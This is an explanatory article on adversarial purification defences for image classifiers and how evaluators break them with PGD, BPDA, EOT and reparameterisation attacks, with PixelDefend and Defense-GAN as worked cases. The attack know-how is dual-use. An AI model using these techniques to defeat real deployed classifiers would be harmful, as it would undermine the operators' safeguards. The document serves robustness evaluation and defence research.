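# How adversarial defences that purify inputs before classification are attacked and evaluated

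## Purification defences and how their robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. Most of the research concerns images. The change is usually too faint for a person to notice, but it can make the classifier label a photograph of a ship as a frog. One well-known defence, adversarial training, alters the classifier itself by generating adversarial examples during training and teaching it to label them correctly. Adversarial purification leaves the classifier unchanged and places another component, the purifier, in front of it. The purifier transforms every incoming image to remove whatever an attacker may have added, and the classifier then labels the result.

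In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) introduced purification as a family of defences and explained the reasoning behind it. They trained a generative model, which learns what the images in a training set look like, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes. The model gave adversarial images systematically lower probabilities than clean ones, although it had no information about the attacks or the classifier. Perhaps, then, the classifier fails on these images because its training data contained nothing like them, and moving them slightly towards more probable images would restore its accuracy. Random noise in the same experiment weakens this inference, because it also made images improbable but did not reduce accuracy as much. Low probability alone therefore does not make an image adversarial, and raising the probability need not undo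 an attack.

Purifiers are practical because they work with classifiers already in use and can be designed without a list of the attacks they will face. Their robustness is hard to measure, however, because the standard test is a gradient-based attack, and many purifiers run long, random loops that gradients propagate through poorly.

### The budget and the attacker

A budget, written ε, limits how much the attacker can change the image. Without it, the attacker could replace the ship with a frog. Most work on purifiers measures the change in the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value. Digital images store each colour value as an integer from 0 to 255, so the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 (rounded to 0.031 in some papers) lets the attacker change all 3,072 values in an image at once, each by at most eight steps, or about 3% of the range. On ImageNet, which has larger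 photographs in a thousand classes, the usual budget is 4/255.

Take an image x with true label y and a classifier f that gives each class a score. An attack succeeds if it finds a perturbation δ such that

$$\arg\max_k f(x+\delta)_k \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

The last condition only requires that the result is still a valid image.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture, the weights and the full defence. For a randomised defence, this attacker knows the distribution of the random numbers but not the values drawn at test time. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) makes the same assumption for purifiers,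 including access to any auxiliary model.

This deliberately favours the attacker, because a defence that works only while its details are secret may not work for long. Athalye and colleagues also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power. They argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. This applies to purifiers, which can make a single classification hundreds of times slower. The delay slows attackers and evaluators by the same factor, but it does not by itself protect any image.

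### Projected gradient descent

To find δ, the attacker turns the search into an optimisation problem. A loss function L measures how wrong the classifier is on an image, and the attacker looks for the permitted image on which the loss is highest. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the natural test of a defence:

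$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(f(x_t), y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient ∇L shows, for each colour value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. PGD keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by the same small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns any value that has moved more than ε from the original image to the edge of its allowed range. With ε at 8/255 and α at 2/255, a value reaches that edge after four steps in the same direction, and the remaining steps can correct the direction. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as arguably the most widely used first-order attack, meaning one that uses gradients but no higher derivatives.

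The loss has many local maxima, and PGD may stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a much higher loss, though they granted that isolated higher maxima could exist. However, they tested ordinary networks, whose gradients are easy to compute accurately, so the experiment does not show that PGD is as reliable against a network with a long purifier in front of it.

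### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under a given attack. Suppose an evaluator attacks 100 images and breaks 40 of them. The robust accuracy is 60%. Among the 60 survivors there may be images for which no adversarial example exists within the budget, and there may be images for which one exists and the attack missed it. The experiment cannot tell them apart. Write R\* for the true robust accuracy, the share of images that no permitted perturbation can break, and R(A) for the figure under attack A. Then

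$$R^{*} \le R(A) \quad \text{for every attack } A,$$

and a weak attack makes a weak defence look strong.

Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to show that a defence fails, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A mathematical proof can sometimes give a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, list a classifier for handwritten digits that has a verified lower bound of 93.32% and scores 93.96% under their attacks, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. An evaluation that uses only attacks gives no lower bound. If a classifier behind a purifier still labels 70% of images correctly under PGD, its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 70%.

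### The purifiers

A defence with purifier g and classifier f classifies an input image x as f(g(x)). The designer wants g(x) to stay close to x, because a purifier that changed the content of the image would lower clean accuracy.

An autoregressive purifier such as PixelDefend predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and replaces it with the most probable value within a small range of the original. A GAN uses a generator network to turn random vectors into realistic images. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) searches for a generator output close to the given image and classifies that output. An energy-based model assigns low energy to plausible images, and the purifier moves the input towards lower energy in many small steps, usually with some noise. Diffusion purifiers add a measured amount of random noise to the image, then repeatedly run a trained denoising network,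 which is intended to remove the perturbation along with the noise. In test-time optimisation, the purifier takes gradient steps on the input to improve an auxiliary score, such as how consistently the classifier labels two altered copies of the image.

Nearly all of these defences run a loop. PixelDefend goes through the image value by value, and the others repeat an update, in some cases more than a thousand times.

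### The gradient through a loop

Suppose the purifier has K steps. Start with $x_0 = x$, let each step compute $x_k = h_k(x_{k-1})$, and let the classifier receive $x_K = g(x)$. PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to x, the image the attacker controls, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L = J_1^{\top} J_2^{\top} \cdots J_K^{\top}\, \nabla_{x_K} L, \qquad J_k = \frac{\partial x_k}{\partial x_{k-1}} .$$

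Each J is a Jacobian, the table of partial derivatives of one step's output with respect to its input. For a CIFAR-10 image, it has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, or over nine million entries. Software computes the product without ever writing out these tables. It starts with the classifier's gradient at the right-hand end and multiplies it by each transposed Jacobian in turn, from the purifier's last step back to its first.

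The gradient then depends on a product of K matrices. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio analysed the same product for networks that apply one layer repeatedly (*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2012). If every step stretches vectors by at most a factor η below 1, the gradient shrinks at least as fast as η to the power K. The gradient can explode only if some steps stretch vectors by a factor greater than 1, but such steps do not guarantee that it will. Metz, Freeman and colleagues found the same mechanism in physics simulators and learned optimisers (*Gradients are Not All You Need*, 2021). They note that such a gradient can be formally correct but useless to an optimiser.

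The case of one dimension, where each Jacobian is a single number, shows how quickly this goes wrong.

| Factor per step | After 100 steps | After 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶⁹ |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1.01 | 2.7 | 3 × 10⁶ |
| 1.1 | about 14,000 | 10⁶² |

Single precision, a common number format for neural networks, cannot represent a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵ or above about 3 × 10³⁸. If a value starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, it falls below that range after roughly 980 steps, and the computer stores an exact zero. With a factor of 1.1, it exceeds the range after about 930 steps.

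The table includes rows for 0.99 and 1.01 because a factor of 0.9 may be too pessimistic for a real purifier. Many purifiers change the image only slightly at each step, so each Jacobian is the identity matrix plus something small, and the factors are near 1. Whether the gradient survives 100 or 1,500 such steps depends on the purifier and has to be measured, because the length of the loop alone does not show that an attack through it is hopeless.

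### Small gradients, zero gradients and lost directions

PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it tolerates small gradients better than the table suggests. Multiplying every entry by 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ changes no signs, and the attack takes the same step. Uniform shrinking does no harm until the entries underflow to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the image then stops changing. If the attack ends without finding an adversarial example, the evaluator counts the image as robust.

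Croce and Hein show that this can happen without a loop. Their example is a CIFAR-10 classifier whose predictions are so confident that the usual cross-entropy loss is almost flat, and nearly every entry of the gradient is exactly zero in finite arithmetic. PGD with automatic step sizes on that loss left the classifier with 79.67% robust accuracy, close to its clean accuracy of 81.30%. Dividing the classifier's raw scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, restored the gradient and gave a far more accurate estimate of its robustness. AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks, reduced the measured robust accuracy to 40.22%.

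An attacker can use the same trick on a purifier. Only the direction of the gradient matters, so the attacker can rescale the gradient after every backward step to keep it from becoming too small or too large to store.

Rescaling the gradient does not help when it grows or shrinks at different rates in different directions. If an image has just two directions of change, and the gradient is multiplied at each step by 1.1 along one and 0.9 along the other, then after 100 steps the first component is about 500 million times larger than the second. Single precision carries about seven significant digits, so when the two components are added in the same pixel, rounding erases the smaller one, and the sign of the gradient at that pixel depends only on the larger.

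For longer loops, mathematicians describe the effect with Lyapunov exponents, which are average logarithmic growth rates along different directions. *Gradient Flossing* (2023) states that in recurrent networks, positive exponents correspond to exploding parts of the gradient and negative exponents to vanishing parts. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) ties the trainability of these networks to the ratio between the largest and smallest stretching in the whole product. The same ratio applies to an attack through a purifier, although the attacker adjusts pixels instead of weights.

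A gradient describes the loss only very close to the current image, and an exploding gradient may be accurate over an even smaller region. Pascanu and colleagues suggest that where the gradient explodes, the curvature does too, which makes this region tiny. For training, they propose clipping the gradient, which caps its length. Clipping does not help the attacker, because PGD already ignores the length and moves each pixel by α. A step of 2/255 may therefore land well beyond the region that the gradient describes.

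A gradient can also vanish for a legitimate reason. If a purifier maps every image near x to the same clean image, small changes to x don't affect its output, and the correct gradient is zero. Pascanu and colleagues describe this situation in recurrent networks, where the system settles into an attractor, a state that it reaches from anywhere nearby, and the derivative with respect to the starting point goes to zero. But when there are several attractors, there are boundaries between them, and a starting point on the far side of a boundary leads to a different attractor. A zero gradient at x is therefore compatible both with a purifier that is sound across the whole perturbation budget and with one that has a boundary two pixel steps away. The evaluator needs another search method to tell which is the case.

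### Memory

The backward pass also uses a lot of memory. Multiplying by the Jacobian of step k requires the intermediate values that the network computed during that step of the forward pass. Because the backward pass starts from the last step, the software stores the values from every step until the backward pass reaches them. The unrolled loop is one very deep network that repeats the same layers at each step, so memory grows in proportion to the number of steps. If one evaluation of a denoising network takes half a gigabyte, a purifier with 100 steps takes 50 gigabytes and one with 1,500 steps takes 750.

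Nearly all the memory needed to backpropagate through a purifier is taken up by the layers inside each step. The images passed between steps take up very little, about 12 kilobytes each for CIFAR-10, so gradient checkpointing stores them and recomputes the rest. For purifiers defined by a differential equation, the adjoint method computes the gradient by solving another equation backwards. An attacker short of memory may instead use a shorter loop or an approximate gradient, but the measured robust accuracy then depends on how good the approximation was.

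### Randomness and expectation over transformation

Many purifiers draw new random numbers on each run, so the same image gives a slightly different output and a different gradient each time. An attacker who follows the gradient from one run optimises against random numbers that the purifier will not use again.

The usual answer is expectation over transformation, or EOT. Write ω for the random numbers in one run. The attacker raises the average loss over all possible draws, and because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, a sample of N runs gives an estimate:

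$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[L(f(g(x;\omega)),y)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x L\big(f(g(x;\omega_i)),y\big).$$

One defence for ImageNet classifiers randomly resized each image and then randomly padded it with zeros. Its designers had tested it with an attack that used a small fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and had dismissed an attack over a larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce the accuracy to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier erred ten times out of ten.

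Unlike resizing, which is a single operation, a purifier may apply a thousand random operations in a loop. Metz and colleagues simulated a walking robot with a random control policy and computed gradients through more and more steps of the simulation. The loss averaged over random seeds stayed smooth, but the variance of the individual gradients grew exponentially with the number of steps. Averaging N samples reduces the error only by a factor of the square root of N, so if a gradient's noise is a hundred times its signal, it takes about 10,000 runs to make the two equal. They note that in such cases, estimating the gradient from loss values alone can be more accurate than backpropagation. However, that approach works poorly in many dimensions, and even a small image has thousands.

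It is unclear how far this applies to purifiers. The same paper stresses that its systems are not chaotic everywhere. In a simulation of packed disks, gradients behaved well near a stable arrangement and badly from a random start. Gradients could well behave better for a purifier that draws images towards stable, clean ones, but even then an attack takes a lot of computation. An attack with 100 PGD steps, 20 purifier runs per step and 100 purifier steps per run needs 200,000 purifier steps forwards and as many backwards for one image, or two billion each way for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Evaluators therefore often test slow defences on a subset of the images.

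### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues called these failures obfuscated gradients, meaning gradients that a defence's design makes useless to an attacker. They distinguish three kinds.

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because some operation has no usable derivative or because the arithmetic is unstable. PixelDefend's choice of the single most probable value for each pixel is an operation of this sort.
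- Stochastic gradients depend on random numbers drawn at test time, so that one run gives a poor estimate of the direction that works on average.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very deep computation, such as a network that a defence applies again and again to its own output.

A purifier can have shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients at once. Attackers handle shattered gradients with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real purifier forwards and a simpler differentiable function backwards. They handle stochastic gradients with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over the purifier's randomness. Where gradients vanish or explode, a change of variables sometimes lets the attacker avoid differentiating through the purifier's loop. "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" used these methods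 to examine nine ICLR 2018 defences that claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

An obfuscated gradient means that a gradient attack gives the evaluator very little information about a defence, not that the defence is weak. The same paper lists signs that gradients may be obfuscated: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, an attack without access to the weights beats one with it, random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, or success does not rise as the budget grows. The most useful check removes the budget. An attacker who may change every pixel freely can submit a real picture of another class, so robust accuracy has to reach zero. If it stays above zero, the attack is at fault. The paper acknowledges that a defence can pass all of these checks and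 still have obfuscated gradients.

### AutoAttack

PGD leaves choices such as the step size and the loss to the evaluator, and an evaluator who wants a defence to succeed has little reason to tune them well. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove these choices. Two of its four attacks are versions of APGD, which is PGD with automatic step sizes. APGD starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if too few recent moves have raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then restarts from the best point so far. One version uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which is computed from the classifier's raw scores. This ratio is the true class's lead over the best wrong class, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. The attack lowers the ratio until it turns negative and the label changes.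 Multiplying all the scores by the same factor doesn't change the ratio, so an overconfident classifier can no longer flatten the loss. AutoAttack uses a variant of the DLR attack that targets nine chosen wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, changes the image by random search and uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if the classifier still labels it correctly under all four attacks.

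AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 deterministic models. The gap exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Adversarial training held up, with the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues falling from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Another CIFAR-10 defence shows why it is useful to include an attack that doesn't use gradients. Its clean accuracy was 79.28%, which FAB did not reduce at all. The better version of APGD reduced it to 32.34%, and Square Attack, a black-box attack, reduced it to 20.44%. A black-box attack outperforming every white-box attack is a sign that the defence hides its gradients.

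For random defences, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step, dropped FAB from AutoAttack because its perturbations sit so close to the decision boundary that a little noise undoes them, and reported means over five runs. Their random models included an energy-based classifier that, much like a purifier, refines its input with ten sampling steps before labelling it. Its designers had reported 47.6% robust accuracy at 8/255. AutoAttack reduced this to 9.92% without any gradient through the refinement steps, using adversarial examples generated on a version of the model that skips them.

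AutoAttack is not enough to establish how robust purifiers are in general. Croce and colleagues note that it was not designed for defences that optimise at test time, and that RobustBench, the public leaderboard built around standard evaluation, excludes models that have zero gradients, are random or run an optimisation during inference. Many purifiers fall under more than one of these exclusions. That leaves adaptive attacks, each designed with full knowledge of a particular defence. In Croce and colleagues' tests, the most effective attack varied between defences. A purifier's robust accuracy therefore depends on the attacker's skill and computing time, and two purifiers with the same published figure may have faced very different attacks.

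## PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, two early generative purifiers to be circumvented

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both appeared at ICLR 2018. Both papers argued that the purifier's loop would keep an attacker from computing a useful gradient. That same year, Athalye and colleagues attacked both defences without differentiating through either loop. They reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9% using a much cruder gradient. Their attack left Defense-GAN with 55% accuracy, which other researchers later reduced to 3%.

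### How PixelDefend purifies an image

PixelDefend's generative model, a PixelCNN, works through the colour values row by row and predicts each one from those before it. The probability of the whole image is the product of these predictions:

$$p(X) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

For every position, the network gives 256 probabilities, one for each integer the value could take. Ideally, the purifier would return the most probable image within a fixed distance of its input:

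$$\max_{X^*} \; p(X^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|X^* - X\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_{\text{defend}}.$$

Nobody can solve this exactly in reasonable time. Song and colleagues tried a standard gradient-based optimiser, but from most starting points it made the image less probable, so they used greedy decoding instead. The purifier starts at the top left and replaces one value at a time. It reads the probabilities of the 256 possible values, discards those more than ε_defend from the input's value, and keeps the most probable of the rest. If the input value is 120 and ε_defend is 16, the candidates run from 104 to 136. The purifier then moves to the next value, and its later predictions depend on the values it has already replaced. The result need not be the most probable image overall, because the most probable choice at one pixel can lead to less probable choices later.

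On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues set ε_defend to 16, twice the usual attack budget of 8. The clean original is therefore always among the images the purifier can return, although greedy decoding may not find it. A larger ε_defend would let the purifier alter each pixel more, but with more risk of changing what the picture shows. Even at 16, purification lowered their ResNet classifier's accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%.

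The strongest attack tested at a budget of 8/255 reduced this classifier's accuracy to 0% without the purifier and 46% with it. Combining an adversarially trained classifier with a variant of PixelDefend that leaves already probable images unchanged raised accuracy to 70%.

For these figures, Song and colleagues used the classifier's weights to compute adversarial examples without accounting for the purifier, then purified them. The basic iterative method, a form of PGD, and the Carlini-Wagner attack both reduced the undefended classifier to 0% accuracy. Purification raised accuracy to 46% under the basic iterative method and 78% under Carlini-Wagner. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so its images lie barely across the decision boundary, where a small correction is probably enough to bring them back. The 78% is therefore weak evidence of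 how the defence would perform against an attacker who expects a purifier.

### The case against an end-to-end attack

Song and colleagues did consider an attack on the purifier and classifier together, and gave three reasons to think that it would rarely work.

The PixelDefend paper reports an attack that unrolled the purification process into a differentiable network and ran the basic iterative method through it. The gradients vanished, and after about ten hours of computation for 100 images, the attack returned the original images unchanged. The attack never leaves its starting point when the gradient is zero, so the experiment tested no perturbations.

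Their other two reasons concerned image probability. Gradient methods had failed to make images more probable, so they expected gradient attacks to struggle as well. They had also trained the PixelCNN and the classifier separately, so a change that raises an image's probability would seldom also cause a mistake. But the attacker only needs the classifier to mislabel the purified image, and can leave it to PixelDefend to make the image more probable. Song and colleagues left the question open, promised to release their code and invited others to attack PixelDefend.

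### Backward pass differentiable approximation

Athalye and colleagues started from the designer's need to keep the purified image close to the input, g(x) ≈ x. If g behaves much like the identity function, the attacker can borrow the identity's derivative, which is 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(\hat{x})}.$$

This is the simplest form of backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. One step of the attack goes as follows.

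1. Run the real purifier on the current image x to get u = g(x).
2. Run the classifier on u and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate from the loss to u, and stop there.
4. Use this gradient as if it were the gradient with respect to x, take the usual PGD step, and project the result back into the budget.

The attacker replaces the purifier's whole product of Jacobians with the identity matrix. The purifier then cannot make the gradient vanish or explode, and the backward pass needs only as much memory as a backward pass through the classifier alone.

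A single-pixel example shows why this can work. The purifier g rounds the pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.25. The classifier computes f(u) = 3u − 1 and gives the correct label as long as the result is negative. The attacker starts at x = 0.30 and wants to raise f.

The purifier rounds 0.30 to 0.25, and the classifier f returns −0.25. Every input between 0.125 and 0.375 also rounds to 0.25, so the true derivative at 0.30 is 0, and an attacker who uses it can't tell whether to raise or lower the pixel. BPDA replaces the purifier's derivative with 1 and multiplies it by the derivative of f at 0.25, which is 3. The result is positive, so the attacker raises the pixel. Adding 0.10 brings it to 0.40, which the purifier rounds to 0.50, and f then returns 0.5, which gives the wrong label.

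The value 3 is the slope of the defended classifier's overall trend, not its slope at x = 0.30. The defended classifier f(g(x)) is a staircase that rises by 0.75 each time x increases by 0.25. The true derivative at x = 0.30 is zero because the step is flat there, while BPDA gives the direction in which the staircase rises. BPDA still cannot find an adversarial example where none exists. With a budget of 0.05, the attacker could get no further than 0.35, which still rounds to 0.25, so the attack would rightly fail.

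### Why the replacement is made only on the backward pass

Dropping the purifier from the attack can make the attacker stop too early. In the example, the classifier would receive the raw pixel and return 0.02 at x = 0.34. This is positive, so the attacker would stop and claim success. But the real defence rounds 0.34 to 0.25, returns −0.25 and gives the correct label. If the attacker runs the real purifier forwards, the attack continues until the pixel passes 0.375 and the purified value is misclassified.

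Athalye and colleagues found that the attack was completely ineffective when they replaced PixelDefend on both the forward and backward passes. If the replacement is the identity function, the attacker is attacking the bare classifier and hoping that the perturbation survives purification, as Song and colleagues did in their own evaluation. The forward pass has to use PixelDefend itself because it determines where the attacker measures the loss. Errors in the backward pass are less serious because they only make some steps point in a poor direction, which later steps can correct. BPDA therefore usually needs more iterations than an attack with an accurate gradient.

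The identity is only one possible replacement. In general, suppose some layer s of the defended network has no useful derivative. The attacker finds a differentiable function q that behaves like s, computes s on the forward pass, and uses the derivative of q on the backward pass:

$$\nabla_x L \;\approx\; \left(\frac{\partial q}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_u L \,\Big|_{u=s(x)} .$$

Attacking thermometer encoding, another ICLR 2018 defence, requires this general form. The encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like the column in a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Because the encoding turns one number into ten, the identity cannot stand in for it, so Athalye and colleagues used a ramp that rises gradually where the encoding jumps from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, a model that used the encoding without adversarial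 training kept 50% accuracy under the designers' own attack and 0% under BPDA.

BPDA works better the more closely the replacement follows the real operation. The identity function is a much poorer approximation of a long random loop, such as an energy-based purifier with 1,500 noisy steps.

BPDA suits PixelDefend well because no purified value can differ from the input by more than 16/255. It reduced accuracy to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.031, where Song and colleagues had reported 46%. The systems differed, since Athalye and colleagues used a newer PixelCNN and a classifier with 95% clean accuracy, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 37 points. They also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust, which undercuts Song and colleagues' claim that the two defences reinforce each other.

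### Defense-GAN

Defense-GAN searches for the generator output nearest to its input x. It starts from a random latent code z, the short vector that the generator G turns into an image, and runs L steps of gradient descent on the squared distance between G(z) and x:

$$z_{l+1} = z_l - \eta \, \nabla_z \|G(z_l) - x\|_2^2 .$$

It does this from R random starting codes, keeps the code z\* whose image is closest to x, and classifies G(z\*). Samangouei and colleagues used 200 steps and ten starting codes in most of their experiments. Their main test set was MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits.

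PixelDefend limits how far each pixel value may move. Defense-GAN has no such limit, but it can only return images from the range of its generator G, the set of all images G can produce. The designers expected clean images to lie near this set and adversarial images to lie further away, so that projecting an adversarial image onto the set would remove the perturbation.

Running Defense-GAN's search for too many steps can weaken the defence. Under a black-box attack, one classifier's accuracy rose from 80% with 25 steps to 93% with 400, then fell to 91% with 1,600. On clean images, accuracy kept rising, to 99.6%. Samangouei and colleagues explain that a long search begins to reproduce some of the adversarial noise along with the digit.

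They also argued that the loop made the defence hard to attack with gradients. The classifier's input depends on z after L updates, each containing a gradient, so the attacker has to differentiate through all of them. They ran such an attack and reported that one classifier kept 98.8% accuracy against the one-step method FGSM, which could change every pixel by up to 0.3. With only 25 search steps, accuracy was 94.7%. They concluded that a longer loop makes the defence much more robust.

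Their experiment supports at least two other explanations. A longer search may give the attacker a worse gradient. A shorter search also reconstructs clean digits less accurately. On another of their classifiers, clean accuracy was about 93% with 25 steps and 98.6% with 200, so poorer reconstruction, rather than the attack, may explain some of the difference between 94.7% and 98.8%.

### Adversarial examples that the generator can draw

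To avoid the search loop, Athalye and colleagues used reparameterisation, which means optimising over a different variable. Instead of adjusting the pixels of x directly, the attacker writes x = h(z) and adjusts z, having chosen a differentiable function h such that

$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for all } z.$$

The purifier g leaves every image of the form h(z) unchanged, so f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)) and the attacker differentiates only through h and the classifier f. For Defense-GAN, the obvious choice of h is the generator G, because if x is already an output of G, then the nearest output of G is x.

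The attack starts from the code whose image is closest to the original digit and then minimises

$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z)),$$

where ℓ falls as the classifier gets the generated image more wrong and c sets the balance between the two terms. It found an adversarial example for every image, in under a minute each. The average distortion was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for a classifier without any defence. These values are the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) divided by the 784 pixels, so they correspond to norms of roughly 2.1 and 1.5. By this measure, the principle behind Defense-GAN makes the attacker's perturbation less than half as large again, and leaves 0% accuracy.

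The result also contradicts the intuition behind the defence. The generator was trained only on real digits, but it can still produce images that lie close to the test images and that the classifier misclassifies. Projecting an image onto the generator's range cannot remove a perturbation if the perturbed image is already in that range.

These images did not fool the real Defense-GAN, however. Its search starts from random codes and stops after a fixed number of steps, so it does not reproduce its input exactly and usually ends at a nearby code that generates a slightly different image. This difference can move an adversarial example that only just crosses the decision boundary back to the correct side. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, replacing the search with the identity function on the backward pass, and reduced accuracy to 55% with distortions of up to 0.0051. The inaccuracy of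 the search protected the remaining images, although the designers had never offered it as a defence.

### From 55% to 3%

Nicholas Carlini, one of the attackers, presented the unfinished attack as an open challenge in a conference talk in 2018. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) met this challenge in a July 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense*. They had run into the same obstacle with photographs of faces, where images from the generator's range fooled the classifier but not the complete defence.

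Their solution was to look for an image whose neighbours are misclassified too. They kept x = G(z) but added random noise τ to the generated image and maximised the average loss:

$$\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\mathcal{L}\!\left(G(z) + \sigma\frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\right)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\|G(z)-x\|_2}{784} \le 0.0051 .$$

The loss is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the true class, and σ sets the length of the noise vector. The attack averages over 100 noise samples at every step, so if the defence's search ends slightly off target, the classifier still gets the resulting image wrong.

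This attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on the 10,000 MNIST test images to 3% with the search settings of Athalye and colleagues (20,000 steps and 20 starting codes). Samangouei and colleagues had used 200 steps and ten starting codes, which makes the reconstructions vary more from run to run. To allow for this variation, Jalal and colleagues tried noise lengths from 1 to 3.5 instead of 0.5, and accuracy fell to 5%.

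The attack is a form of EOT, but the noise it averages over differs from the randomness the defence uses. Jalal and colleagues approximated the whole search as returning the input plus a small error, which was accurate enough to defeat the defence. They never differentiated through the search, so its length gave no protection.

The budget was fairly generous. A distortion of 0.0051 corresponds to an ℓ2 norm of 4.0, while Jalal and colleagues used norms of 1.5 and 2.5 in their own adversarial training experiments on MNIST. But the FGSM attacks in the original Defense-GAN paper allowed norms of up to 8.4. The 3% result therefore refutes Samangouei and colleagues' claim, but it does not show how the defence performs at much smaller budgets.

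*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes Defense-GAN as broken by this attack. *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (2022) reports that the simpler BPDA attack also lowered Defense-GAN's accuracy by 59% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. *Invert and Defend* (2019) replaced Defense-GAN's search for a latent code with a trained network that predicts the code. Its projection is almost exact and fully differentiable, so an evaluator can attack it with ordinary gradients. This removes the accidental protection that Defense-GAN got from a poor search, but makes the evaluation more informative.

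### The nine defences of the 2018 study

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN were the two generative purifiers among the nine ICLR 2018 defences that Athalye and colleagues examined. The table gives the accuracy of each defence, used alone, under their attacks.

| Defence | Data | What spoils the gradient | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Jumps from 0 to 1 | BPDA with a ramp | 0% |
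| Input transformations, such as compression and rebuilding the image from clean patches | ImageNet | Non-differentiable and random operations | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detector based on distances between neighbouring examples | CIFAR-10 | Search for nearest neighbours | High-confidence adversarial examples for the bare classifier | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off neurons | CIFAR-10 | Randomness | EOT with 10 samples | 0% |
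| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Randomness | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Long loop | BPDA with the identity | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Long loop | BPDA with the identity | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Nothing | Iterative gradient attack | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Nothing | Iterative gradient attack | 15% |

The rows are not a ranking, because the data and budgets differ. Cascade adversarial training was attacked with a budget of only 0.015, half that used against the other CIFAR-10 defences, and the neighbour-distance detector was never proposed as a defence. Still, only the two methods that left the gradient intact held up to their original claims. Their designers had tested them against strong iterative attacks from the start and had claimed less.

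### Five symptoms of obfuscated gradients

Each of the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list rules out a particular favourable reading of the robust accuracy.

- If a one-step attack beats an iterative one, the iterative attack is probably stuck at a local maximum, and its result is not close to the best that an attacker can do.
- If a black-box attack beats a white-box one, the white-box evaluation did not make good use of its extra knowledge.
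- If an attack without a budget fails on some images, those failures cannot be evidence of robustness.
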